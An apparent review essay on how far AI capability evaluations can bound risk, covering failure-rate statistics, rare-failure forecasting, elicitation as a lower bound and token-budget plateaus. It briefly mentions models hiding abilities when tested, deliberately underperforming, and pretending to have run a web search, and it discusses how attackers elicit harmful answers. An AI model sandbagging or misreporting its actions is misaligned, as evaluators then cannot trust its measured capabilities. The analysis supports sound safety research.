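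Wilks' formula also gives the number of campaigns needed to establish the 90%. A team that succeeds in 29 out of 29 independent campaigns on the control can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is at least 90%, because 0.9^29 is just below 0.05. If it failed in even one, it would need to run more. The campaigns take a lot of expert work, but the team could reuse the result for every later model that is similar enough to the control.

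The similarity is itself an assumption. A new model might recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do. The success rate from the control would then be too high, as Kaur warns, and the clean result would be weaker evidence than the calculation implies.

### Sampling from real conversations

To measure failures in everyday use, a developer can sample from real traffic instead of writing a benchmark. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took anonymised ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next answer. An automated grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they used the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compared the rates.

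Across 60 comparisons from three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of this error to differences between the test environment and the real product. A larger sample would have narrowed the confidence interval without correcting that part of the error.

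On average, the forecasts were also no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They did better where rates had changed by at least half, which is the more useful case for a safety claim because a developer mainly needs warning of changes.

Williams and colleagues had also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in at least 0.003% of traffic, and an audit after the release found none. By the rule of three, 100,000 conversations without such behaviour would support a bound of 0.003%. They acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing at least one such failure is about 10%.

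### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Popular models answer billions of requests a day, so even a failure rate of one in 10 million matters. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), a project led from Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues try to predict such failures from a small test in which none occurred. They extract more information from each query than whether the model passed or failed.

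A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that it refuses today may succeed on another attempt. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of one in 1,000 will usually look safe in a test, but it is much closer to failure than a query with a probability of one in a billion. The forecast uses the queries that come closest to failing:

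1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test query and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line and extend it to the much smaller shares that matter in deployment.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a roughly straight line for many distributions. If the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the riskiest query's elicitation probability by the same fraction. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, so the fraction is two thirds. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 0.2%,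 and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a version of Claude to write 100,000 queries for each substance. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and compared them with the highest risk found among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could compute from the model's internal probabilities without repeated sampling.

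The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts of the riskiest of 90,000 queries, made from 900 queries, were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. The average error across the main experiment was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts were very far off. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

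The forecast underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. It leans towards caution, but much less than the reactor method, which is designed to underestimate the true 95th percentile only about 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues give a best estimate without a confidence level and leave uncertainty estimates to future work. A regulator could require an added safety margin, but would have to base its size on experience with many forecasts.

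The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that adversaries do not adapt their queries to the model. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt, and that people may put models to new uses as capabilities grow. They hope that past conversations or small public trials can supply representative queries for many kinds of risk. In the misuse experiment on the riskiest query, they checked forecasts against at most 90,000 queries, so forecasts for billions would be reliable only if the line stayed straight far beyond the range they tested.

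### Follow-up work on rare failures

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines when the line fails. Even if test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, the test may be too small to include the most dangerous kind of prompt. Suppose that one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, but a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. A line fitted to the other prompts would not predict the resulting failures.

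Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts labelled toxic, and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. This is much worse than the 34% that Jones and colleagues reported, although the behaviour and the models were different. Schwarzer and Niekum also propose training a model so that its failures are easier to forecast. This reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, and by a factor of about three on the toxic prompts. They warn that this training may lower a model's risk scores without making it safer.

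Other researchers have reduced the number of answers needed to measure elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of a single sentence, which misses every other wording of the same dangerous information. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of any harmful answer to a given query. Its method alters the model's internal activity so that the model gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure. The estimates matched those from ordinary repeated sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers often cannot use it.

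Angell and colleagues also show that testing one answer per prompt can greatly understate the risk from an attacker who can repeat a request. When Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, chose the most likely word at every step, it answered only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Harmless-looking changes in wording could also shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. With thousands of reworded requests, though, estimates from 30% of them reliably predicted the highest risk among the remaining 70%.

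Another approach estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. If one random prompt in ten produces a mildly bad answer, one in ten of those prompts produces a worse one, and so on, six stages reach a probability of one in a million without a million tests. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often models produce endless or repetitive answers, in some cases with only 200 tests. They generated their prompts from an artificial distribution and caution that their results don't estimate how often the failures occur in deployment. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, concentrated their tests on inputs likely to cause errors. They found that models with indistinguishable benchmark scores can have substantially different failure rates.

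### What developers could claim if the assumptions hold

Suppose a developer draws 2,995 prompts independently and at random from the requests that users will make, and a reliable grader finds no harmful answers. The developer can then say with 95% confidence that fewer than one request in 1,000 will produce a harmful answer. This claim has the same form as the reactor criterion, but its limit on the failure rate is one-fiftieth as high. At a million requests a day, it still allows almost 1,000 harmful answers daily. The developer can add a forecast to estimate much rarer failures, provided that the riskiest queries follow the trend it extrapolates and that attackers do not adapt.

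For dangerous capabilities, the claim would be based on campaigns instead of prompts. If testers have shown that they nearly always find the capability in a comparable model that has it, a few independent campaigns that fail to find it in the new model are strong evidence that the new model lacks it, or at least that attackers with the same methods and resources would not find it.

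## The case that capability tests give only a lower bound

Failed campaigns are evidence about attackers who use the same methods as the testers, but real attackers may use other methods, including some that nobody has invented yet. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish what a model is able to do but not what it is unable to do. When a model fails to complete an attack, evaluators know only that it failed under those conditions. Further training, better software tools or a new way of interacting with the model might let it succeed. Barnett and Thiergart think more thorough testing cannot remove this limit as long as evaluators infer capability from observed behaviour.

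### Capability as a maximum

The argument needs a definition of capability, but none is settled. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, treat the question as a problem for philosophy. For a threat model, though, a fairly simple definition is enough.

Let b be the budget of the people in the threat model, which includes their money, computing, skill and time. Let M(b) be the set of all elicitation methods they could carry out with that budget. A method here is a complete plan: the prompts, the tools, any further training, and the number of attempts. For each method m, let p(m) be the probability that it gets the model through the dangerous task. The model's capability in these people's hands is the highest of these probabilities:

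C(b) = the maximum of p(m) over all methods m in M(b)

Testers try only some of these methods. Let L be the highest success rate among those they try. Every method they try is in M(b), so L is a lower bound on the capability, C(b). Trying another method can raise L but can't lower it. L equals C(b) only if the testers tried a method as good as the best one in M(b).

The inequality L ≤ C(b) holds for true success rates. A measured rate can be too high by luck, especially if testers try many methods a few times each and report the best score. Scoring the winning method on fresh runs corrects this. The inequality also assumes that attackers could use every method the testers used, which is sometimes false because a developer's staff can work with a version of the model that has had no safety training. L may then be higher than C(b), which matters a great deal for the main reply to this argument.

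The phrase "upper bound" can be confusing here. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) uses it for the best result AI agents can achieve under favourable conditions, for instance when a person steps in to clear an obstacle unrelated to the task. Finding that result takes effort on a few tasks rather than the large samples needed to measure average performance. In the notation above, the best result evaluators obtain this way is still L.

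### Two methods tried and one untried

Suppose a threat model counts an AI model as dangerous once attackers can use it to break into a certain kind of network 25% of the time. Three methods are within the attackers' budget, but the testers think of only two and run each 100 times.

| Method | True success rate | Successes in 100 runs | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: a carefully written prompt | 2% | 2 | 0.2% to 7.0% |
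| B: the same prompt with software tools | 10% | 10 | 4.9% to 17.6% |
| C: further training on similar break-ins | 60% | not tried | none |

The testers report that the best method works about 10% of the time, and that even the top of its interval is below the threshold. If they ran method B 1,000 times and saw 100 successes, the interval would narrow to between 8.2% and 12.0%. With 1,000 successes in 10,000 runs, it would be 9.4% to 10.6%. The extra runs would make the estimate for method B more precise, but the model would still succeed 60% of the time in the attackers' hands.

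Now suppose that method C works only 5% of the time. The capability is then 10%, and the testers are right to call the model safe by this standard. Their data would look the same in both cases, because the success rate of method C has no effect on runs with A and B. The test therefore leaves the odds between the two cases unchanged. The testers can favour one only by using evidence from outside the test, such as experience with how much further training has helped earlier models.

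A clean result has the same limit, since 59 failed runs with method B would leave method C as open as before.

### Why the gap has no confidence level

In the example, the testers would miss method C every time they repeated their evaluation, because they did not leave it out by chance. Their conclusion that the model is below the threshold would be wrong in practically every repetition if C works 60% of the time, and right in practically every repetition if C works 5% of the time. A 95% confidence level would require the conclusion to be right in 95% of repetitions, and nothing in the procedure ensures that.

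Testers could attach a confidence level to their result if they drew elicitation methods at random from a complete list. For example, they could pick 59 at random from all the published techniques. The result would then apply only to published techniques, not to a new one an attacker might devise, and nobody can say what share of all possible methods has been published.

Reactor analysts work with bounded ranges. The largest possible pipe break is a complete severing of the largest pipe, and analysts can search breaks systematically by size. They may still set a range too narrow or overlook a physical effect, but a reviewer can object to a stated range. Capability testers have no such range to state, because elicitation methods have no natural order and no maximum.

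The most promising way around this is to sample whole campaigns, as Kaur suggests, and let each team invent its own methods, so that the sample includes some invention. However, the teams have to resemble the attackers in skill, resources and knowledge, and the result covers the share of campaigns that succeed rather than the best campaign. If 100 groups attacked the model and each had an independent 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 99.4%. One success may be enough, and a group that publishes its method makes it available to all the others, whereas one bad run in a reactor analysis doesn't make the next run worse.

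### How much a failed search is worth

Barnett and Thiergart go beyond the inequality and argue that failure to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited it as well as possible. Their main example is a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws at first and 71% after other researchers gave it better tools. They also point out that a model can learn from what it reads during a task. A model that narrowly fails at each step of an attack may therefore look safe in tests but still pick up the missing skills when someone gives it the right material.

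METR accepts that testers may miss something but gives more weight to a serious failed attempt. In its example protocol, METR (2024) says that if a developer's team cannot get much more out of a model in a month, this is "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. But it warns that the team may have been unlucky and missed a simple trick, and that general progress with AI agents may later make the same gains easy.

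These positions are compatible. METR claims that easy, large improvements become less likely after a good search, which is reasonable because a month's work by skilled people would find many of them. It doesn't follow that no improvement exists, or that the search has established a limit with a known error rate. A regulator can therefore use METR's claim as evidence, but not as a bound in the sense of the 95/95 criterion.

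METR's procedure accounts for chance and for later improvements in separate steps. If the 95% interval for the model's score includes the danger threshold, testers either rerun all the tasks until the interval excludes it, correcting for early stopping, or treat the model as above the threshold. They then raise the score to allow for improvements that others might make later. METR considers the difference between 95% and 99% confidence unimportant here, because most of the uncertainty is about whether the threshold is in the right place. It also says that the interval is meant to reduce measurement noise and is not part of an explicit argument that bounds the risk.

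Allowing for later improvements is the harder part. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) aims to estimate the capabilities that people could reach with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", without requiring testers to do all of that work themselves. Testers improve the model's performance on practice tasks, then score it on separate test tasks. They may stop once they have fixed every spurious failure and dealt with either all the major kinds of failure or the five most important ones. Finally, they declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that they consider their safety margin sufficient.

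METR recommends that another team check the declaration by trying to beat the score. This is a good test because the second team could prove the first one wrong. If the second team doesn't beat the score, the evidence for the declaration is stronger, but a method neither team tried might still beat it. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation using them.

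An early attempt to measure the margin shows how an interval can leave out the uncertainty that matters. METR (2024) improved the tools and prompts of an agent based on GPT-4, which raised its success rate on 195 tasks from 30% to 38%, each plus or minus 6 points. METR calculated those 6 points by resampling the tasks, so they show how much the score might vary with a different set of tasks. They don't include possible gains from techniques METR hadn't used, such as training the agent on human demonstrations, or from full access to the model's weights, which METR lacked. METR discusses these possible gains without quantifying them and concludes that its estimate of the margin may be too low. The estimate may also be too high, because METR had picked tasks on which it expected to see differences between agents.

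### Capability of the model or of the system

In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) call a developer's own evaluation a lower bound because it measures only what the developer's prompts, tools and training budget brought out. An outsider with better software around the model, more computing power or different intuitions about its strengths can get better results. They cite a comparison in which the same model solved between 20% and 80% of a set of tasks, depending on the software around it.

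Riegler and colleagues tested a small model with 1.2 billion parameters on a program of about 550 lines in which they had planted nine security flaws. Several copies of the model, working in a purpose-built system, found all nine. When the researchers removed the system's hand-made parts, including a pattern detector and a collection of prepared test inputs, the model could no longer trigger any of the flaws and pointed to the right line of code for only two.

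This result supports the lower-bound argument less than it may seem to. Riegler and colleagues had adjusted the system to these nine flaws over five versions, and they attribute most of the finds to conventional software analysis. Another part of the system had already found the one flaw credited to the model. So the tools uncovered little hidden ability in the model.

If M(b) includes tools that could carry out the attack on their own, C(b) will be high even for a weak model. An evaluator therefore needs to estimate the highest success rate the same people could reach without the model, and subtract it from the estimate of C(b). This baseline is also a maximum over methods, so testers may underestimate it too. The difference between the two estimates could be too high or too low.

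This difference mattered in a dispute in June 2026, when a US export-control order suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the order was prompted by a method that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same, relatively simple flaws. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after its researchers had tested the safeguards. Riegler and colleagues see this as a disagreement about measurement, because there was no agreed way to measure how much the method added to what was already possible.

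Riegler and colleagues want developers to publish capability results as lower bounds and to report the test conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) similarly argues that when academic research makes a claim about a model without saying how its capabilities were elicited, the claim applies only to a testing configuration. Riegler and colleagues criticize access restrictions, but they accept that restricting access to a model is a rational precaution if its developer cannot bound what others will get out of it.

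### A threat model limits the attacker

The best reply is that a safety claim only has to cover the methods available to the people in the threat model, given their limited budget. If the attackers in the example cannot afford further training, method C is not in M(b), and the capability is 10%, as the testers found.

Testers need only one method that works at least as well as the attackers' best, so they don't have to try every method. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes how a developer can replace the untrusted user with a "bounding adversary", a team of testers at least as dangerous as that user. A team of 100 full-time contractors, for example, would probably be more numerous and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might misuse the model. Both groups can read the same published research. The comparison then depends on whether the testers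 have more labour and skill than the attackers, which people can investigate without listing every method.

Barnett and Thiergart agree that tests can, in principle, assess misuse of an existing model if the testers are better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. Testers can gain this advantage by using versions of the model without safety training, or by training the model for the dangerous task. But the advantage disappears if someone steals or publishes the weights. Barnett and Thiergart also think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important routes to harm or fail to bring out models' full capabilities.

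Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines elicitation by the effort that a motivated bad actor would make. It concedes that there will always be some way to improve the model's performance, but considers exceeding that effort probably too conservative. It leaves the right amount of effort as an open question.

A calculation suggests that testers need to do more than match the attacker. If one testing campaign and one attack have equal skill and resources and differ only in luck, the attack has up to an even chance of finding the better method. With n such campaigns and k attacks, all independent, the probability that at least one campaign finds the best method is at least n/(n + k). To reach 95%, testers need 19 campaigns for every attack. Testers with greater skill or better access would need fewer, but nobody can calculate how many fewer without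 evidence about the attackers. Developers do not always supply this evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework only half marks on this point because the framework lists elicitation methods without linking them to the efforts of potential attackers.

### What the budget does not limit

The reply works best for amateurs with few resources who can reach the model only through the developer's servers. It is harder to apply to governments. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators may be unable to match a state's specialists, and that the relevant facts about those specialists are classified. Riegler and colleagues answer a version of the reply, that most attackers lack the expertise to build good software around a model. They agree that this is true of the typical attacker, but say that policy on offensive AI is aimed at state-aligned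 groups and organised criminals, who have the expertise. Once such software is published, it also soon becomes available to people who could not have built it.

The set of methods M(b) available on a fixed budget b can grow, because researchers keep publishing better techniques. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could find a bounding adversary for "the entirety of the ML research community" and recommends repeating the evaluation as methods improve. This works while the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can still restrict it. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer withdraw the model if a later test reveals a danger.

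An attacker's budget also does not help if the worry is that the model itself will act harmfully without human direction. Barnett and Thiergart point out that such a system might use abilities that no human evaluator had managed to bring out. More generally, a behavioural test gives an upper bound only if the model does not underperform on purpose. Mahran (2026) derives this condition formally for a model's ability to tell inputs apart in *What Lies Beyond Perception*.

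Some defenders of capability tests accept a forecast in place of a strict bound. In an online discussion titled *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?*, one participant argues that tests cannot guarantee how a model will behave under future elicitation techniques, but that evaluators could predict a range of capabilities and act if the 95% upper end crossed a threshold. That 95% would be a probability based on a model of how elicitation improves, not on the number of test runs. To calculate it, evaluators would have to know how much scores tend to rise with more elicitation effort.

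## Does measured capability level off as testers spend more effort?

Suppose a model solved 12% of a set of attack tasks with a million tokens per attempt, and still solved 12% with ten million and a hundred million. Its testers would have some reason to believe that more tokens would not help anyone else either, so their lower bound on the model's capability would start to serve as an upper bound too. Tokens are the easiest kind of effort to study this way because testers can count them and raise the limit in steps.

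### Seven benchmarks with large token budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has looked for such plateaus. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covers up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with limits of 5 to 100 million tokens per attempt. Two of the benchmarks test hacking. One consists of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, short exercises in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden string of text. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network.

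Every model made five attempts at every task. When the history of an attempt grew too long for the model to read at once, the software replaced the older part with a summary. The model could also revise and resubmit its answer up to 999 times. On the five benchmarks outside hacking, McFadyen and colleagues ran two versions, with five attempts in each. They told the model whether each submission was correct in one version and only acknowledged the submission in the other. The hacking results came from earlier AISI tests, in which models learned whether they had succeeded.

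A task counts as solved from the first correct answer onwards, so the curve of solved tasks against tokens can rise or stay flat but never fall. To decide whether it has flattened, McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget:

growth at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log10(2)

Dividing the gain from the last doubling by log10(2), about 0.3, gives the gain per tenfold increase. The curve counts as having reached a plateau if that gain is below 1 percentage point, which means the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

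By this definition, all ten models that attempted the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. The definition is a convention, not a statistical test. Each model made 355 attempts at these tasks, so it counts as still improving if as few as two attempts first succeeded in the second half of the token budget. Two such successes are little evidence of how much further a particular model might get, but the fact that all ten models met the definition suggests that the limit was too low to show where they level off.

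On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The two that had levelled off were the oldest, which seemed to lack the necessary skills, and the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had already completed a large share of the steps.

The table gives the results for the other five benchmarks. Each gain is the average over six models when the budget rises from the top of the usual range to the study's limit. The size of that rise differs between benchmarks, so the fourth column gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

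| Benchmark | Usual budget and tested limit | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase | Models still improving at the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (12 maths problems) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (100 expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 | one of six without feedback, two with it |
| TerminalBench (86 command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 | all six |
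| SWE-Bench Pro (100 software tasks) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 | mixed |
| HealthBench (100 medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | none |

Scores on FrontierMath rose by about 12 points, but this figure is uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench each rose by about 0.3 points. This is much better evidence of a plateau for HealthBench, where the budget grew 625-fold, than for SWE-Bench Pro, where it less than doubled. The gain on TerminalBench looks small only because the limit was not much higher than the usual budget.

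### Why larger budgets keep solving more tasks

AISI had seen the same pattern in hacking a few months earlier, in long tests it ran with the security company Irregular. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March 2026, reports that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, so testers who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' abilities.

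Many older models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake, so extra tokens rarely helped. This changed with the models released around November 2025. The early plateaus were real, but anyone who used them to set the token budget for the next generation would have set it too low.

At the limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and at most $60. An attacker with $10,000 could pay for about a thousand such runs, so the test's limit was far below what even an attacker with a modest budget could spend.

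AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, suggests why the curves rise so steadily. For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any model had used to succeed. The two grew roughly in proportion. Models used thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute and millions for an hour-long task, while work that takes a week needs billions. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend. But if a benchmark contains tasks of many lengths, each increase in the token budget lets models complete a few more.

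A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. The limit also affects estimates of the longest hacking task, measured in human working time, that the best models can complete 80% of the time. The estimate is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Failure at 50 million tokens is weak evidence that a model can't carry out an attack that would take a skilled person several weeks.

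### Evidence for a ceiling

The main evidence that measured capability levels off comes from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns for models from every release period the analysis covered.

Measured capability can show diminishing returns without levelling off. If every doubling of tokens adds three points to the score, going from 1 to 2 million tokens adds three points, and so does going from 50 to 100 million, which takes fifty times as many extra tokens. The score rises until the model has solved every task, even though each extra token adds less. AISI's results on hacking also show diminishing returns in this sense.

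In published results on four question-answering benchmarks, Ruiloba Portilla also reports real plateaus, and even declines, beyond a certain number of tokens. For each half-year of releases, Ruiloba Portilla grouped the runs into bands by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band. In most periods, the run with the most tokens did not have the highest score. The number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew from one period to the next, although not on every benchmark.

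These curves combine results from different models, whereas AISI followed each model as its budget grew. A weak model that writes at length can therefore pull down the average at the high end even if extra tokens would still help a stronger one. The data were also sparse, and the analysis did not cover repeated attempts. The analysis does support Ruiloba Portilla's more limited conclusion that, for a given amount of training, there is probably an upper limit to what extra tokens can add. The curves cannot show where that limit lies for a new model.

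Scores can also level off in longer tasks. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examines agents that train other models. On the two easier benchmarks, an agent that used more tokens than the baseline scored clearly better, and most of the gain came early. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition and the hardest test in the study, about 14 million extra tokens led to one more solved problem, which could have been chance. The agent used them to refine its original strategy instead of finding a better one. This is good evidence that more tokens alone would not have helped much, but a person who suggested a different strategy might still have raised the score.

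### When the test makes the curve flat

McFadyen and colleagues warn that a flat curve may be due to a test protocol that allows too little time, handles long histories badly or gives the model few chances to revise its work. They therefore describe the weak gains on HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro as results of their protocol and do not rule out larger gains with other methods.

On HealthBench, for example, the curve was flat near the 10-million-token limit because almost every attempt had ended before reaching it. The software ended an attempt when a model kept submitting equivalent answers, and at least 99.5% of attempts ended this way.

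How testers divide a fixed token budget can change the capability they measure. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared its budget. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one answer above the median score rose from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, and the chance of a correct answer rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. To benefit from this, a user has to recognise the best answer, which is often easier in hacking than in medicine because a break-in clearly succeeds or fails. Splitting the budget helped newer models less, and on FrontierMath it lowered the scores of three of them.

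Feedback also affected where performance levelled off. On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic's Opus 4 levelled off when it received no feedback on whether its answers were correct, but was still improving at the limit when it did.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, worked out when an agent should start afresh. They gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes or speeding up a program, where nobody knows the best possible solution. For comparison, they calculated what independent attempts would achieve. The best of n attempts beats the best of m with probability n/(n + m), the same kind of ratio that applies to competing test campaigns and attacks. On the Elo scale, which converts win rates into ratings in chess, making ten times as many attempts always adds 400 points.

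All four agents kept improving over the whole range. At first, several gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, but at the largest budgets all of them gained less, so it would have been better to spend the tokens on fresh starts. On one packing problem, three parallel sessions that shared 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points, which means they would find the better solution about 82% of the time. Ten short sessions did worse than either.

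Liu and colleagues also compared agents with people in programming contests. The agents' results levelled off within a day, while the best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook them. Better solutions therefore existed than the ones the agents had reached when their progress slowed. An attacker working with a model could supply some of what the model lacks, and a test of the model alone would not measure that help.

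### Tools and further training

For other kinds of effort, most of the evidence is before-and-after comparisons, such as the jump from 5% to 71% that Barnett and Thiergart cite, and there are few curves like AISI's. *Frontier Lag* cites work by METR in which better elicitation made much more difference on some AI agent tasks than a newer version of the model did.

Tools also affect how much a model can do with its tokens. AISI's models could use 50 million tokens only because the software kept summarising their history, and AISI could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the software rather than the models. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple set of tools throughout, and they call their results a conservative lower bound on what more tokens can achieve.

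Sometimes a model fails before it reaches the part of a task that the test is meant to measure. Mythos Preview did not complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first. AISI cautions that this result does not necessarily show a weakness at attacking industrial systems. Better tools or a little human help with the first part could change the score considerably.

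Further training can change what a model does with every token. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that training a model to reason at length before it answers raises its scores on some benchmarks as much as using ten times the computing in the original training of a similar-sized model would.

Training may also restore abilities that a developer tried to leave out. In October 2026, AISI reported on protein models with public weights whose developers had excluded certain material from the training data as a safeguard. The filtering was effective, but AISI found that it would not necessarily withstand fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. A low score for such a model may therefore no longer hold after someone trains it further.

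Gains from tools and training often come in steps. The score may stay flat for a long time until someone finds the right tool or the right examples, and testers cannot tell from the curve whether a plateau is permanent.

### A fixed budget buys more each year

Many threat models cap an attacker's budget, but the same money buys more AI each year. Roodman and Bye, of the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, 2026). That cost fell about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

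The rate starts at about 75-fold a year, when a model first reaches the score, and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year.

These rates give a rough idea of how long a bound based on an attacker's budget can last. Suppose a model stays below the danger threshold even when testers spend K times as much as the attackers could, and the price of a given result falls by a factor of r each year. The attackers can then afford what the testers did after

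log K / log r years

If testers spend a hundred times the attackers' budget, attackers will be able to afford the same effort after 1.8 years if prices fall 13-fold a year, or after 2.9 years if they fall fivefold. If testers only match the attackers' budget, they have no margin, and the bound starts to go out of date on the day of the test.

The bound probably lasts longer than this for a single model. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, which is often a newer one, while a certificate covers the model that the testers examined, which may get cheaper more slowly. If attackers can switch to a newer model, the old one's limits no longer hold them back, but the old one also adds less to what they could do without it.

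The switch may not take long. On hacking tasks, AISI found that recent models with public weights performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* put the lag at a year or less for models that run on a consumer graphics card. A developer who argues that amateurs cannot afford a dangerous capability should therefore set a date when the argument expires and test again before then.

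### When a plateau could serve as a bound

AISI is trying to define what it calls minimum informative budgets by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve stops growing as the token budget rises. This would help testers decide how many tokens to use. They would need more evidence to treat that plateau as an upper bound on the model's capability.

First, the curve has to stay flat over a wide range. Suppose none of 355 attempts at the capture-the-flag tasks first succeeded during the last doubling of the budget. By the calculation behind the rule of three, testers could be 95% confident that such a doubling raises the success rate by less than 0.84 percentage points. But a hundredfold increase is between six and seven doublings, so a rise too slow for the test to rule out could still add more than 5 points. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by making more attempts or by showing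 that the curve stays flat at budgets well beyond what attackers could spend.

The attempts must also have used the tokens allowed, unlike those on HealthBench, and the benchmark must still contain harder tasks for the model to solve. Readers often cannot check even the token budget, because 42 of the 61 published sources on these benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed did not report a token limit.

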